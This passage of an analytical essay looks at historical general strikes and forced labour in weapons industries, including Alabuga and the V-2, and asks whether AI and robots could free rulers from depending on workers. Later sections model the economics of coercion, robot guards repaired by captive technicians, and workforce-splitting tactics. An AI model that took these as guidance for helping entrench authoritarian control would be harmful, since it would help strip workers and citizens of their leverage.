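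Oil still had weak points. The Iraqi Communist Party concentrated on a pumping station called K3, where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided, and on the workshops that did all the repairs for Iraq's railways. The historian Hanna Batatu, whom Mitchell quotes, judged that a stoppage of ten to fifteen days at the workshops would have halted every train in the country. This is a rare estimate of how soon a transport network would fail without its mechanics.

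In 1948 oil workers closed the K3 station for two weeks. The company then surrounded it with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to walk 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them in Fallujah. The company could not find replacements quickly, so it shortened E in the formula. In Palestine in 1936, the British had instead replaced strikers. They broke a strike at Haifa by putting naval engineers in charge of the trains and bringing Jewish workers into the port and the oil refinery.

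### Russia in October 1905

Russia had more than 40,000 miles of railway by 1905, most of it state-owned, and its railway workforce had nearly doubled in ten years, according to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*. About 750,000 people worked on the lines. The government needed them for military transport as well as trade, because hundreds of thousands of its soldiers were still in Manchuria after it lost a war with Japan.

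Leon Trotsky, who soon afterwards led the workers' council in St Petersburg, wrote that the railwaymen's union was planning a general railway strike for the opening of the Duma, a new advisory assembly. The union held back two lines whose workshops were ready to stop on 1 October (Russian dates then ran 13 days behind those in western Europe), but the strike began in Moscow about a week later anyway. According to Historydraft's *1905 Russian Revolution*, more than two million people in all industries were on strike by 13 October and hardly any trains were running. Russian Life's *The Other Russian Revolution* (2015) dates the complete halt to 16 October. Ministers had to travel by steamer to see Tsar Nicholas II at his palace on the coast.

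On 17 October the tsar signed a manifesto that promised freedom of speech and assembly and an elected parliament with power to block laws. *Russia's Railwaymen, July-October 1917* (2017) credits the railwaymen's organisation with direct responsibility for this concession. This slightly overstates its role, since printers, factory workers and many professionals had also stopped work, and peasants were burning estates. But it was the railway strike that prevented the government from moving troops, food and coal to deal with the other strikes and the peasant unrest.

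The tsar later took back much of what he had conceded. *October General Strike of 1905* explains that the promise of a constitution divided the opposition, and that by early 1906 the government had restored its authority through bloody repression that would not have been possible in October. In December 1905 workers in Moscow revolted and the railwaymen struck again, but soldiers kept the line from St Petersburg open, and a regiment of guards arrived by train and crushed the revolt. The strikers had to stop nearly the whole network to paralyse the government, which needed only this one line to defeat Moscow. In April 1906 French banks led a loan of 2.25 billion francs, which made the tsar less dependent on his new parliament for money.

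### Northern Ireland in May 1974

In January 1974 a government that shared power between Protestant and Catholic parties took office in Northern Ireland. Many Protestants opposed it, mainly because of a planned Council of Ireland that would give the Irish Republic a say in Northern Ireland's affairs. On 14 May the Ulster Workers' Council, a new group backed by Protestant paramilitaries, called a general strike.

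On the first morning of the strike, many people went to work as usual. Power cuts then closed factories, and paramilitaries blocked roads and threatened people who tried to get through. By 20 May the power stations were generating about a third of their normal output, according to Melaugh's chronology in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. Nobody seems to have had a reliable count of the strikers. According to Hansard (1974), the record of debates in Parliament, an opposition spokesman asked for the number on 22 May, but Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible, gave none. Rees said that electricity supply was a little over 30% of normal and that the shipyard and other heavy users had stopped.

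Only two power stations were running by then. The commerce minister, John Hume (1974), told the regional assembly that one of them depended on a single generator that had mechanical trouble, and that either half of the system could collapse at any moment. Two days later Hume said that there was rarely any sign of the strike west of the River Bann, yet people there were running out of oil and other essentials. A few hundred power and fuel workers were harming districts where the strike had almost no support.

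On 18 May officials told the regional government that the Army could not run the power stations on its own. Rees later explained to Parliament, as Hansard records, that servicemen could maintain only limited services and in some areas needed help from managers, who refused it. Melaugh notes that managers and power station technicians had at first opposed the strike. Many people who would not join a strike will also refuse to help soldiers break one, so a ruler cannot assume that everyone who stays at work is a potential replacement.

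Knox (1974), in *Stopping Ulster's clock*, reported that senior officers, too, advised against using troops for civilian work, though not out of sympathy for the strikers. The Army eventually took over 21 petrol stations and two oil depots on 27 May. The Workers' Council replied that soldiers would now have to deliver the bread and milk as well, and that Ballylumford, the largest power station, would close at midnight. The head of the regional government, Brian Faulkner, resigned the next day, and political power returned to London. The strike had lasted two weeks and cost an estimated £225 million.

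The strike had advantages that most strikes lack. Melaugh ranks the Protestant community's sense of alienation above the support of power and fuel workers as a cause of its success, and calls the British response shambolic. The government that the strikers defeated was also a regional one, only five months old. They never endangered the British state, which had the Army and paid much of Northern Ireland's budget.

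A second strike three years later shows how much depended on the power workers' choice. In May 1977 another Protestant group called a general strike, and police recorded about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in three days, according to CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict. The Ballylumford power station supplied about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity at the time. Its workers refused to shut it down as long as other workers ignored the strike, and the strike collapsed.

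The government was also better prepared. NZPA's *Last-minute bid to halt strike* reported that 1,200 extra soldiers were on their way and that military specialists trained to run power stations stood ready. These specialists may have discouraged the strikers, but officials at the time, according to state papers described in Phoenix's *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*, blamed the strike's failure largely on the lack of a single clear aim that could unite Protestants. Roy Mason, the minister in charge, still thought the strike could easily have succeeded.

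### Iran in 1978 and 1979

Iran under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi produced about six million barrels of oil a day and exported five million. An estimate from the time puts the oil workforce at 67,000. Peyman Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, puts it at 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or about 81,000 people, and nearly twice that if subcontractors' staff are included.

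Mass demonstrations had begun in January 1978 without weakening the shah's hold on power. The oil strikes started at the Tehran refinery on 8 September, the day soldiers shot dozens of demonstrators in the capital, and faded after officials made concessions. A second wave began at Abadan, the largest refinery, on 16 October. This time the workers elected strike committees and demanded an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. When they went on strike again in early December, they openly called for the shah to go.

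The government used soldiers to make workers at two oilfields work at bayonet point, but these workers had joined the strike by the middle of the month. Officials threatened to dismiss strikers, and more than 6,000 people resigned. Exports stopped on 26 December, a loss of about $67 million a day at the 1979 price of $13.34 a barrel. By early January production had fallen by around 96%, to about a quarter of the 960,000 barrels a day that Iranians needed for themselves in winter. Ministries and the military ran short of fuel. The shah left on 16 January, and the monarchy fell on 11 February.

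Newspapers under censorship had said little about the demonstrations, but they could hardly ignore the queues that the strike caused at petrol stations. Jafari argues that these queues convinced many Iranians that the movement could win.

By then the workers were losing control of their own strike. They had committees at each site but no strong national organisation. On 29 December Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled religious leader of the revolution, set up a committee to coordinate the strikes. It persuaded workers to produce enough fuel for the public while exports stayed shut, and by late January it was running most of the industry. In any energy strike, a cold population may turn against the strikers before the ruler gives in, and supplying the public solved this problem. The arrangement also gave Khomeini's supporters the leverage the workers had created. *The Iranian Oil Crisis* (Phillips,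 1979) reports that about 15,000 of the 67,000 workers ignored his order to return to work in February. Within three years the new rulers had suppressed the workers' councils.

Iran is the hardest case for Mitchell's argument. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that the size of the strikes there counts against the idea that oil's physical properties prevent workers from mobilising, and that the outcome depended on ideology and organisation as well. Mitchell does not quite claim that oil prevents mobilisation, since he describes several large oil strikes himself. His point about tankers held up well in 1979. Phillips reports that other producers added more than three million barrels a day and importers drew another two million from their reserves, which together nearly replaced Iran's exports.

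But the shah gained nothing from tankers being able to load in Saudi Arabia. Oil's flexibility protects the companies that trade it and the countries that buy it, but not a government that lives on the income from its own wells. Such a government's foreign customers also have less reason to rescue it if they can buy elsewhere. Mitchell's argument therefore explains why oil workers are weak against importing states much better than it explains their position against the ruler of an exporting one.

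### Venezuela, Belarus and Myanmar

At first, Venezuela's strike resembled Iran's. In December 2002, managers, engineers and tanker captains at the state oil company joined a general strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Oil production fell from around three million barrels a day to an average of well under one million in January 2003.

Chávez survived because he could restore some output before the strikers won. Many manual workers had kept working, and retired staff, soldiers and foreign crews filled some of the gaps. Brazil and other countries sent petrol. The navy took control of a tanker that its captain had anchored in a shipping channel. Chávez had removed disloyal officers after a failed coup the previous April, and the army stayed loyal during the strike. The strike ended in early February, and he dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half the company's staff. Most of the lost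 production returned within months, but independent estimates suggest that the industry, which funded his government, never quite regained its old output.

Few large plants in Belarus stopped completely during the strikes of 2020. After President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a rigged election that August, workers walked out at tractor and truck factories, an oil refinery and the mines of Belaruskali, which produced about a fifth of the world's potash. Most of the mines were working again within days. State firms employed people on short fixed-term contracts, so managers could remove strikers by not renewing their contracts. Police arrested strike leaders. Russia lent Belarus $1.5 billion, kept a police force in reserve and supplied television staff to replace broadcasters who had resigned. When the opposition called a general strike for 26 October, the big factories kept running.

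After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, most railway staff joined a national civil disobedience campaign, and trains largely stopped. Many electricity workers also left their jobs, and households refused to pay their electricity bills. In March, soldiers and police evicted railway families from their government housing in Yangon. The army dismissed strikers, restored a reduced train service and sent soldiers to accompany the staff who collected electricity payments. Exports of natural gas, pumped offshore with the help of foreign companies, brought in over a billion dollars a year. The strike did not remove the generals from power, though armed opponents later took much of the country.

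| Strike | Replacement staff | Arrests and dismissals | Money from abroad | Troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1905 | Too few for a national network | Mostly after the strike | Large loan, six months later | Mostly obedient in October, many mutinies afterwards |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Army could not run power stations alone | Few | Subsidy from London | Obedient, but officers advised against civilian work |
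| Iran, 1978–79 | Too few | Threats led 6,000 to resign | Oil income stopped | Growing desertion, then neutrality |
| Venezuela, 2002–03 | Retired staff, soldiers and foreign crews | About 18,000 dismissals | Reserves and imported petrol | Loyal after a purge |
| Belarus, 2020 | Little need, as most stayed at work | Many of both | Russian loan | Loyal |
| Myanmar, from 2021 | Enough for a reduced service | Evictions, arrests and dismissals | Gas exports | Mostly loyal |

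The three failed strikes had almost everything in common, so comparing them cannot show which cause mattered most. Replacement staff probably mattered most in Venezuela, where the strike had cut output so much that it would have ruined the government if it had continued. The strike in Belarus never cut output that much. Myanmar's case suggests that revenue can matter more to a government than services, because the generals could tolerate stopped trains and blackouts while the gas fields still brought in money.

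### Strikes in 2025 and 2026

Iran's present rulers have studied the shah's fall. During the large protests of January 2026, Reza Pahlavi, the shah's son, urged workers in key industries to strike and cut off the government's money. Robin Mills, who runs an energy consultancy, doubted this would work. He explained in The National's *No end in sight for Iran’s chronic energy problems* (2026) that the oil industry now needs fewer people, and that the state oil company vets its permanent staff for political reliability and pays them well. Contractors have less security, but they earn more than the average Iranian and are reluctant to risk their jobs.

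Sanctions have also reduced the oil revenue that a strike could cut off. Iran exported 1.74 million barrels a day in 2025, about a third of what it had exported before the revolution. A parliamentary committee chairman said that only $13 billion of $21 billion in oil sales between March and November had reached the government, because middlemen had kept some of the rest and some was stuck abroad. A complete stoppage would still do great harm, but the government has years of experience operating with less oil revenue.

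Iranian lorry drivers went on strike in May 2025 over diesel prices, insurance and freight rates. Lorry drivers are harder to vet than oil engineers because many own their vehicles and work alone. But the strikers wanted better terms, and the authorities responded with both arrests and concessions. In February 2025 Greek unions stopped trains, ferries and flights for a day to protest against the government's handling of a fatal rail crash, but the government survived. A one-day strike can show how many people are angry, but it ends before important supplies run out.

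### What the statistics show

Case studies tend to favour famous strikes, so researchers have also compared large numbers of protest movements. *Striking it Free?* (2017), by Charles Butcher, John Laidlaw Gray and Liesel Mitchell, uses new data on whether national trade unions took part in campaigns of civil resistance. It argues that unions give a campaign leverage because the state partly depends on their members, and that their local branches can carry on when the police arrest national leaders. Campaigns that unions joined were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail outright and more likely to lead to democracy. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often, but they were not reliably less likely to fail.

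In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group, such as industrial workers, the urban middle class or peasants, dominated each major anti-government movement between 1900 and 2006. They then compared how often democracy followed each type of movement and how often it followed periods without a mass movement. The link with democracy was very robust for movements dominated by industrial workers and mixed for those dominated by the middle class. In their summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they describe the advantage of worker-led movements as their strongest finding.

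Neither result proves that campaigns succeed because workers stop production. Unions may join campaigns when the government already looks weak, which would make them seem more effective than they are. They also bring meeting halls, money and experienced organisers, any of which could explain the results even if production never stopped. The category "industrial workers" includes people who make shoes as well as people who run power stations. Democracy is also an imperfect measure of success, because the Iranian strikers brought down a monarchy but a theocracy replaced it.

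The studies also describe the past, and automated enforcement would be a much larger change than any their data cover. *Pillars of protest*, a report from Norway's development agency, Norad, finds that mass movements do better when existing organisations support them, but that their success rate has started to decline.

### Enforcers that never waver

Soldiers changed sides during the best-known successful strike, in Iran. Conscripts deserted in growing numbers, and on 11 February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral, which left nobody to defend the government against an uprising that had begun the day before. Drones and robots that reliably obeyed the shah would have kept fighting. The strike may have succeeded only because it helped persuade human soldiers that his rule was over.

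The other two successes fit this objection less well. In January 1905 Russian soldiers shot about 1,000 of 30,000 workers who were marching to petition the tsar, according to *Mutiny amid Repression*. Sailors mutinied that June, but the main wave of army mutinies came after the October manifesto. The tsar therefore made his concession while most of his soldiers still obeyed him, although he could not be sure how long they would. In Northern Ireland the troops stayed loyal throughout, but this did not help the government because they could not run a power station. A dictator might have been willing to shoot the striking power workers, though, and the British government was not.

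Loyal enforcers can shorten E, the time strikers hold out, by arresting leaders, evicting families and guarding the gates. Automated police would do this without the hesitation that has often protected strikers. They would also clear barricades and escort replacement workers, which would have greatly weakened the 1974 strike. But they cannot shorten R unless there are replacements to escort. If nobody else can do the job, each arrest of a skilled worker prolongs the shortage. The ruler then has to bargain with the strikers or force them back to work. In Iran's oilfields, forcing them back at bayonet point kept production going for only a few days.

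Strikes can still cut off fuel and power, and this may even matter more for automated forces, since drones need charging every day and soldiers do not. But a prepared ruler can give the machines much larger stocks than the public has. The automated police force in the earlier example, with its own solar panels and diesel tanks, could run for at least 90 days after grid and refinery workers walked out. If the strikers could hold out for 60 days, the public would have no mains electricity during that time, while the police would not run short. A strike would affect the machines sooner if it included the people who work on them directly, such as drone mechanics and the engineers who keep the data centres cool.

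Cutting off the ruler's income would also work more slowly against robots than against human soldiers. Soldiers need wages every month and go home if they aren't paid, but a ruler who has lost his oil revenue can keep using robots until parts run out. He would still have to pay technicians and buy chips and motors from foreign suppliers.

Automation removes the last step, in which the enforcers give up. Human technicians, officials and officers could still desert, and an effective strike might encourage them to, but machines with power and working parts would go on guarding the palace. Strikers facing them would be more likely to win concessions, as in 1905, than to overthrow the ruler, as in 1979. They would also need to be able to strike again, because a ruler who has made concessions under pressure can use the following months to store fuel, train substitutes and arrest the organisers.

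## Forced and captive labour in weapons and energy industries

A ruler with automated police could lock workers in as well as arrest strikers, and then might not have to keep them content. Germany and the Soviet Union both used prisoners to make advanced weapons, and Russia now builds drones partly with workers who cannot easily leave. Force has worked best for simple tasks that a supervisor can check, while those who got skilled work from captives usually offered them rewards as well.

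### Degrees of compulsion

The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and did not volunteer for. This definition covers people in very different positions. An owner can sell a chattel slave, and a camp commander can work a prisoner to death. Indebted workers may leave once they have repaid the debt, though they may never be able to. Deceived workers agreed to a different job from the one they were given. Confined workers cannot leave the site, even if they earn good wages.

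| Workers | What keeps them there | What they gain by working well |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners at Mittelbau-Dora | Armed guards and the gallows | A little extra food |
| Engineers in Soviet prison bureaus | Prison, and the threat of a labour camp | Good food, sometimes release |
| North Koreans in Russia | Minders, and reprisals against relatives | A small part of their wages |
| Foreign women at Alabuga | Fines, deductions and confiscated passports | Wages |
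| Russian students at Alabuga | Bills for tuition and housing | Wages and promotion |
| Staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Occupying troops, homes and families nearby | Wages |

The table is ordered roughly from most to least coerced, but the Zaporizhzhia staff are hard to place because more than half of them left, while some who stayed had been detained.

### Prisoners building rockets

After British bombers hit the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the SS brought concentration camp prisoners to tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, to set up a new factory for the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp and its subcamps, and about 20,000 died. In the first winter, prisoners slept in the tunnels they were digging. By spring, nearly 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000, who were too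 ill to work, to other camps, where most of them died.

The army had ordered 900 V-2 rockets a month. Production peaked at 600 to 700 a month and totalled nearly 6,000 by March 1945. More than three people died for each rocket built, though many of them had worked on tunnels or other weapons. The historian Michael Neufeld notes in *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) that more people died making the V-2 than were killed by it.

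The SS could treat prisoners this way because it had many more of them. Most of the early deaths were among prisoners who dug and hauled, and the SS could replace them within days. Rocket assembly required more skill, and German engineers and craftsmen worked beside the prisoners to direct them and test what they built. Conditions for the assembly workers improved somewhat in 1944, once production was under way.

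Many of the first rockets had bad welds or loose wiring and needed repair, and others broke up in flight. Survivors described deliberately leaving connections loose, and the SS hanged about 200 prisoners whom it accused of sabotage. Nobody can say how many failures were deliberate, because engineers were still changing the design, suppliers were rushing, and starving prisoners made mistakes. The factory's managers could not tell either, so they had to inspect nearly everything and could seldom prove who had caused a fault.

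### Engineers in Soviet prisons

Prisoners have also done some of the most skilled work in industry. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police put arrested engineers in special prisons, known informally as sharashkas, and had them design weapons. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, led a team of prisoners that produced the Tu-2 bomber. Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, joined Tupolev's team after nearly dying at a gold mine in the Kolyma camps.

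The police gave these engineers decent food, beds, books and capable colleagues. The engineers could be freed if their aircraft succeeded, or sent back to a camp if it failed. Petlyakov was released in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. The police could judge the work without understanding the drawings, because a test flight showed whether an aircraft reached its promised speed.

These engineers had learned their trade as free people, and many wanted to defend their country against Germany regardless of who held them prisoner. The bureaus therefore show that a state can extract existing skill from captives for several years, but not that it could train the next generation in captivity. The aircraft industry also lost many engineers who were arrested but never reached a bureau.

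### How Alabuga gets and keeps its workers

In December 2022, Alabuga had filled only 16 of its 479 drone posts. A deputy director wrote that the shortage was disrupting the whole project and ordered the personnel department to set a date for filling the posts. Alabuga raised salaries, but it also turned to people with fewer choices. In the plans from early 2023 that Faragasso and Albright studied, more than 70% of the day shift came from Alabuga Polytechnic, a technical college, and Alabuga Start, a programme for young foreign women.

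The students have real prospects. A first-year intern earned 16,500 roubles a month (about $185) in 2024, and a third-year student could earn 260,000 as a deputy project manager. Under the enrolment contract, students who leave must repay the cost of their tuition, uniforms and housing. Ukrainska Pravda reports that one medical student told Radio Liberty of a bill for almost 100,000 roubles after expulsion.

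Alabuga Start had recruited in at least 27 countries by mid-2024. Applicants needed to know only 100 words of Russian or English. *Russia Recruits Young Migrant Women From Latin America to Build Iranian Drones* (Riofrio and Lesser, 2026) cites several women who say they expected work in fields such as catering and learned about the drones on their first day in the factory. Alabuga deducts the cost of housing, transport, language classes and medical care from their pay. One woman who expected $600 a month received a sixth of that. After a Ukrainian attack prompted several women to leave, staff took the passports of those who remained. Others had to work a notice period, and women who try to leave are told they must pay a fine.

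Alabuga also monitors students for discontent. They sign a form that lets managers inspect their phones, on the grounds of protecting their "spiritual and moral development". A student told Ukrainska Pravda that psychologists stand beside the guards at the face-recognition gates with questionnaires on deviant behaviour and patriotism, and can stop anyone. An archived job advertisement for a psychologist to monitor student behaviour supports part of this account. The same student described open hostility towards managers, yet production has grown many times over. Resentment evidently does little harm to output when the tasks are simple and workers cannot easily talk in private.

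Writers disagree about whether the women are forced labourers. 38 North's *Alabuga* describes their work as "not necessarily" forced, though it calls the recruitment highly deceptive. Riofrio and Lesser think the programme probably qualifies as both trafficking and forced labour, and Kim (2026), in *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, also alleges trafficking. Some women got out, which supports 38North's view. But a woman who agreed to hotel work and then lost her passport did not volunteer to build drones, so she fits the 1930 definition. The case is less clear for a Russian student who knew what the job was and owes tuition.

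### Did the North Koreans come?

In November 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to bring about 12,000 North Koreans to Alabuga by the end of the year, according to Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025). They would work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour. If they worked six days a week, their total hours would equal those of about 25,000 people working 1,800 hours a year. The new dormitories probably had room for them, since 38 North cites an estimated capacity of up to 13,840 people. But in early 2026 CSIS still described the extent of North Korean involvement as unknown.

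Later estimates are higher but no more certain. A monitoring team from the United States and ten other countries reported in September 2026 that up to 25,000 North Koreans were working in Russia's drone industry, at Alabuga and elsewhere, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026). The team estimated that Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean labourers in all industries at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Russia taps North Korean workers to make drones under fake visas* (2026). Thousands of them work in construction, so the figure of 25,000 drone workers is plausible only if many more people arrived in 2026. The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026), published in October, repeats the Ukrainian figure but gives it as the number of workers already sent.

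A theft conviction provided firmer evidence. *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reported that a court near Alabuga had convicted a North Korean, Kang Chol Hun, of stealing a credit card and spending $133. According to il Giornale's *Costruiscono i droni di Putin* (2026), the court file describes Kang as a trainee at an unnamed company and places the theft in a technology park a few hundred metres from the drone factory. This is the first official record of a North Korean at the site, but it does not show that Kang built drones. By late 2026, at least one North Korean was certainly there and thousands probably were, but nobody had published a reliable count.

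North Korea does much of the coercion itself. Its officials control the workers' movements and contacts, and a worker who defects puts relatives at home at risk. The average wage in Russia is about $7,500 a year. If the state takes 70% to 90%, as the October report says, a worker keeps $750 to $2,250. *Rights Group Uncovers North Korean Forced Labor Network in Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that brokers have also placed North Koreans in other factories that supply the war. Daily NK reports that Russia will take anyone who can assemble drones and sort or carry parts. A supervisor can easily see who is falling behind on these tasks.

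### Zaporizhzhia's reactor staff

Nuclear operators are much harder to replace. On 4 March 2022, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors had a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts, and its roughly 11,000 employees went on running it under armed guard. In October, Russia declared the plant its own and pressed the staff to sign contracts with a new Russian operator. Soldiers had seized the director, Ihor Murashov, a few days earlier, and he did not return to his post. Other employees reported detention and beatings.

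From February 2024 the new operator barred anyone who still worked for the Ukrainian company from the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps inspectors there, reported that about 4,500 people, roughly two-fifths of the old workforce, were then working for the Russian operator and another 940 had applied. That may still have been enough, since a plant this size would have about 3,100 staff at typical American levels. It was more serious that the plant lost people licensed for its particular control rooms and mechanics who knew its equipment. Russia runs reactors of the same basic design and sent staff from its own plants, but they had to learn how Zaporizhzhia differed.

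The last working reactor stopped in September 2022, and none supplied the grid in the next three years. Staffing was only one reason, since fighting repeatedly cut the power lines and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had provided cooling water. Shut-down reactors still need people to keep the fuel cool, but far fewer than running reactors do. The mixture of pressured Ukrainians and imported Russians kept the fuel cool, but its ability to run six reactors at full power has not been tested.

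The occupiers could not replace the operators, but the operators could hardly use this as leverage. Many of their families lived in the town beside the plant, so walking out of the control room would have endangered their own children first. At Chernobyl, which Russian troops held for five weeks in 2022, about 200 technicians and guards stayed on duty for more than three weeks without relief, partly for the same reason.

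### When force makes people work harder

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky set out the economics in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model an employer can pay for "guns", which stands for anything that makes refusing the job worse, such as guards or confiscated passports. He also sets a reward w for success and a punishment p for failure. The worker's effort, a, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker c(a). A worker who succeeds gains w and avoids p, so he adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in:

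c′(a) = w + p

The job must also be no worse than refusing it. Refusing is worth u − g, where u is the worker's best alternative and g is the harm that the guns add. If the employer offers no more than he has to, the two conditions together give:

w = u − g + c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a)

Each extra unit of guns (g) cuts the reward by one unit. The employer pays the reward only when the worker succeeds, so the cut saves him more when effort is high. An employer with guns will therefore demand more effort.

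Suppose a success is worth 51 to the employer, the effort needed to succeed with probability a is as bad for the worker as losing 50a², and the worker's best alternative is worth 4.5. Without armed guards, the employer does best by paying 30 for each success with no punishment for failure, and the worker succeeds 30% of the time. If guards make refusal worse by 9.5, the employer does best by paying 27 for each success and imposing a punishment of 13 for each failure, and the worker succeeds 40% of the time. The employer gains 3.3 per task before paying the guards, while the worker is 9.5 worse off. Force is profitable only if the guards cost less than 3.3 per task, so cheap machine guards would make it profitable in more places.

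Better alternatives (a higher u) protect workers because the employer must offer a larger reward, so he asks for less effort and has less reason to buy guns. A labour shortage has two opposite effects. It encourages coercion by making each worker's output more valuable, but discourages it by improving the jobs available elsewhere. Alabuga fits this pattern fairly well. It raised salaries to attract Russians who could work elsewhere, and put the most pressure on foreigners who could not.

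### Work that is hard to check

The model assumes that the employer can see whether each task succeeded, but many faults appear only later. Suppose 10% of a careful worker's solder joints fail within a month, compared with 15% of a careless worker's. If the employer punishes every failure, the careless worker's punishment rate is only five percentage points higher. To give workers as strong a reason to take care as the punishment of 13 does in the example, the employer would need a punishment of 260. He would inflict it on the careful worker for one joint in ten, so workers would have more reason to hide faults than to prevent them.

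The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that pain suits work that needs effort, such as digging, while rewards suit work that needs care, because frightened and hostile people do delicate jobs badly and can sabotage them. The prison design bureaus fit his argument better than Mittelbau-Dora does, where the SS used terror on welders and electricians too and still got thousands of rockets, though with many defects and extensive inspection.

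AI could make it possible to force people to do more kinds of work. A camera above each bench can record who made each joint, and software can use that record to trace later failures to individual workers. Maintenance is harder to monitor because it depends so much on what workers choose to report. A camera would not show that a reactor operator had heard an unusual vibration and kept quiet.

### Machines guarding their own mechanics

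Guarding captives takes labour too. A ruler who confines 200 technicians and needs 20 guards on duty at all times has to employ nearly 100, any of whom might take a bribe or feel sorry for the prisoners. Patrol robots could do the guarding, but the technicians would then have to repair the robots that guard them.

Let M₀ be the number of technicians the rest of the force needs, s the number of guard robots per technician and r the number of technicians needed to repair each robot. The total, M, has to cover both jobs, so M = M₀ + rsM, which gives:

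M = M₀/(1 − rs)

This example assumes one robot for every two technicians and uses the patrol robots described earlier, which walk 20 hours a day and take two hours to repair.

| Average time between failures | Technicians | Guard robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 208 | 104 |
| 10 hours | 336 | 168 |
| 4 hours | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If the robots fail every 100 hours, eight more technicians replace nearly 100 human guards. If they fail every ten hours, the system still works but needs more people than it saves. If they fail every four hours, each new technician spends all their time repairing the robots needed to guard them. So in ordinary times the arrangement holds as long as the robots are moderately reliable.

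A joint refusal by the technicians would leave the ruler dependent on spares. If each of the 104 robots fails once every 100 hours, about 21 break each day, and 100 spares would last five days. At one failure every 1,000 hours, they would last seven weeks. As with fuel stocks in a strike, the refusal succeeds only if the technicians hold out longer than the spares last and the ruler cannot find substitutes by then.

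Captives who stop work cannot usually hold out for long, because the ruler controls their food and water, and the walls and locks that confine them need almost no repair. In July 1953 as many as 18,000 prisoners stopped work at the Soviet coal mines of Vorkuta. Officials made some concessions, but on 1 August troops shot at least 53 people at one mine and the strike collapsed. The troops did not depend on the prisoners to maintain their rifles, but a ruler with robot guards would depend on captive technicians to maintain the robots, so if he shot the technicians, the robots would stop working sooner.

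The technicians might instead secretly sabotage robots so that many fail at once. A small plot could easily escape notice. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each hidden fault, there is a 60% chance that ten sabotaged robots all pass. With 60 robots, enough to disable most of the guard force, the chance falls to about 5%.

The ruler's best defence is to split the workforce. Only about nine of the 208 technicians are needed to repair the guard robots. He could house those nine elsewhere, pay them very well and hold the other 199 by force. If the 199 refused to work, the drones would still go without upkeep, but the guard robots would keep running, and the ruler could starve the strikers or replace them. A strike could break his hold only if the nine joined it. Threatening the nine would be risky, because they could disable the robots he would use to carry out the threat.

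## Getting by with fewer, less skilled or foreign workers

A ruler who has to trust nine technicians and lock up 199 would be better off if he needed fewer technicians or could replace any of them within a week. Even without general-purpose robots, he can use AI to guide unskilled people through skilled work, stockpile years of spare parts, hire foreign firms to do repairs, and pay a few specialists very highly to stay at their posts. All four methods weaken the existing workforce, but they also make him depend on someone new.

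### Why AI direction might raise output tenfold

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides future industrial growth into three stages: AI-directed labour, robot factories and microscopic machines. In the first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch them and tell them what to do next. The AI also uses the recordings to reorganise whole factories. This stage could begin early because it doesn't require better robots.

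Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much AI could raise output by multiplying three possible gains. The average worker might become twice as productive, since studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might make firms three times as productive, which is roughly the lead top firms have now. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round to about tenfold. They call their note rough and are unsure how large the gains would be, but they think AI direction of workers could in principle spread quite quickly.

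Only the first two gains reduce the number of people behind each machine. If output per worker rose sixfold, the 7,600 workers behind the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 drones would fall to about 1,300. The third would give the ruler more possible replacements to choose from.

The first two gains probably overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers. Top firms also own good machines, and an earpiece cannot provide those or the manual skill that workers gain through practice. David Manheim objected that the estimate might be too low, because it assumes that productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, bringing everyone up to their level would raise output by much more. Studies of manual work seem mostly to support the bell curve.

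A commenter on a forum copy of *the industrial explosion* argued that raw materials would run short. A new mine typically takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, and over four more years to plan and build. Someone replied by asking how much of that time is red tape. Slow mine development is a serious obstacle to growing an economy tenfold, but it matters much less to a ruler who wants to produce the same number of drones with fewer workers.

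### A thousand people or tens of millions

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would be needed if AI directed their work. Cotra proposes a milestone short of full automation, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces sustain a population of AI systems. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through such workers a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

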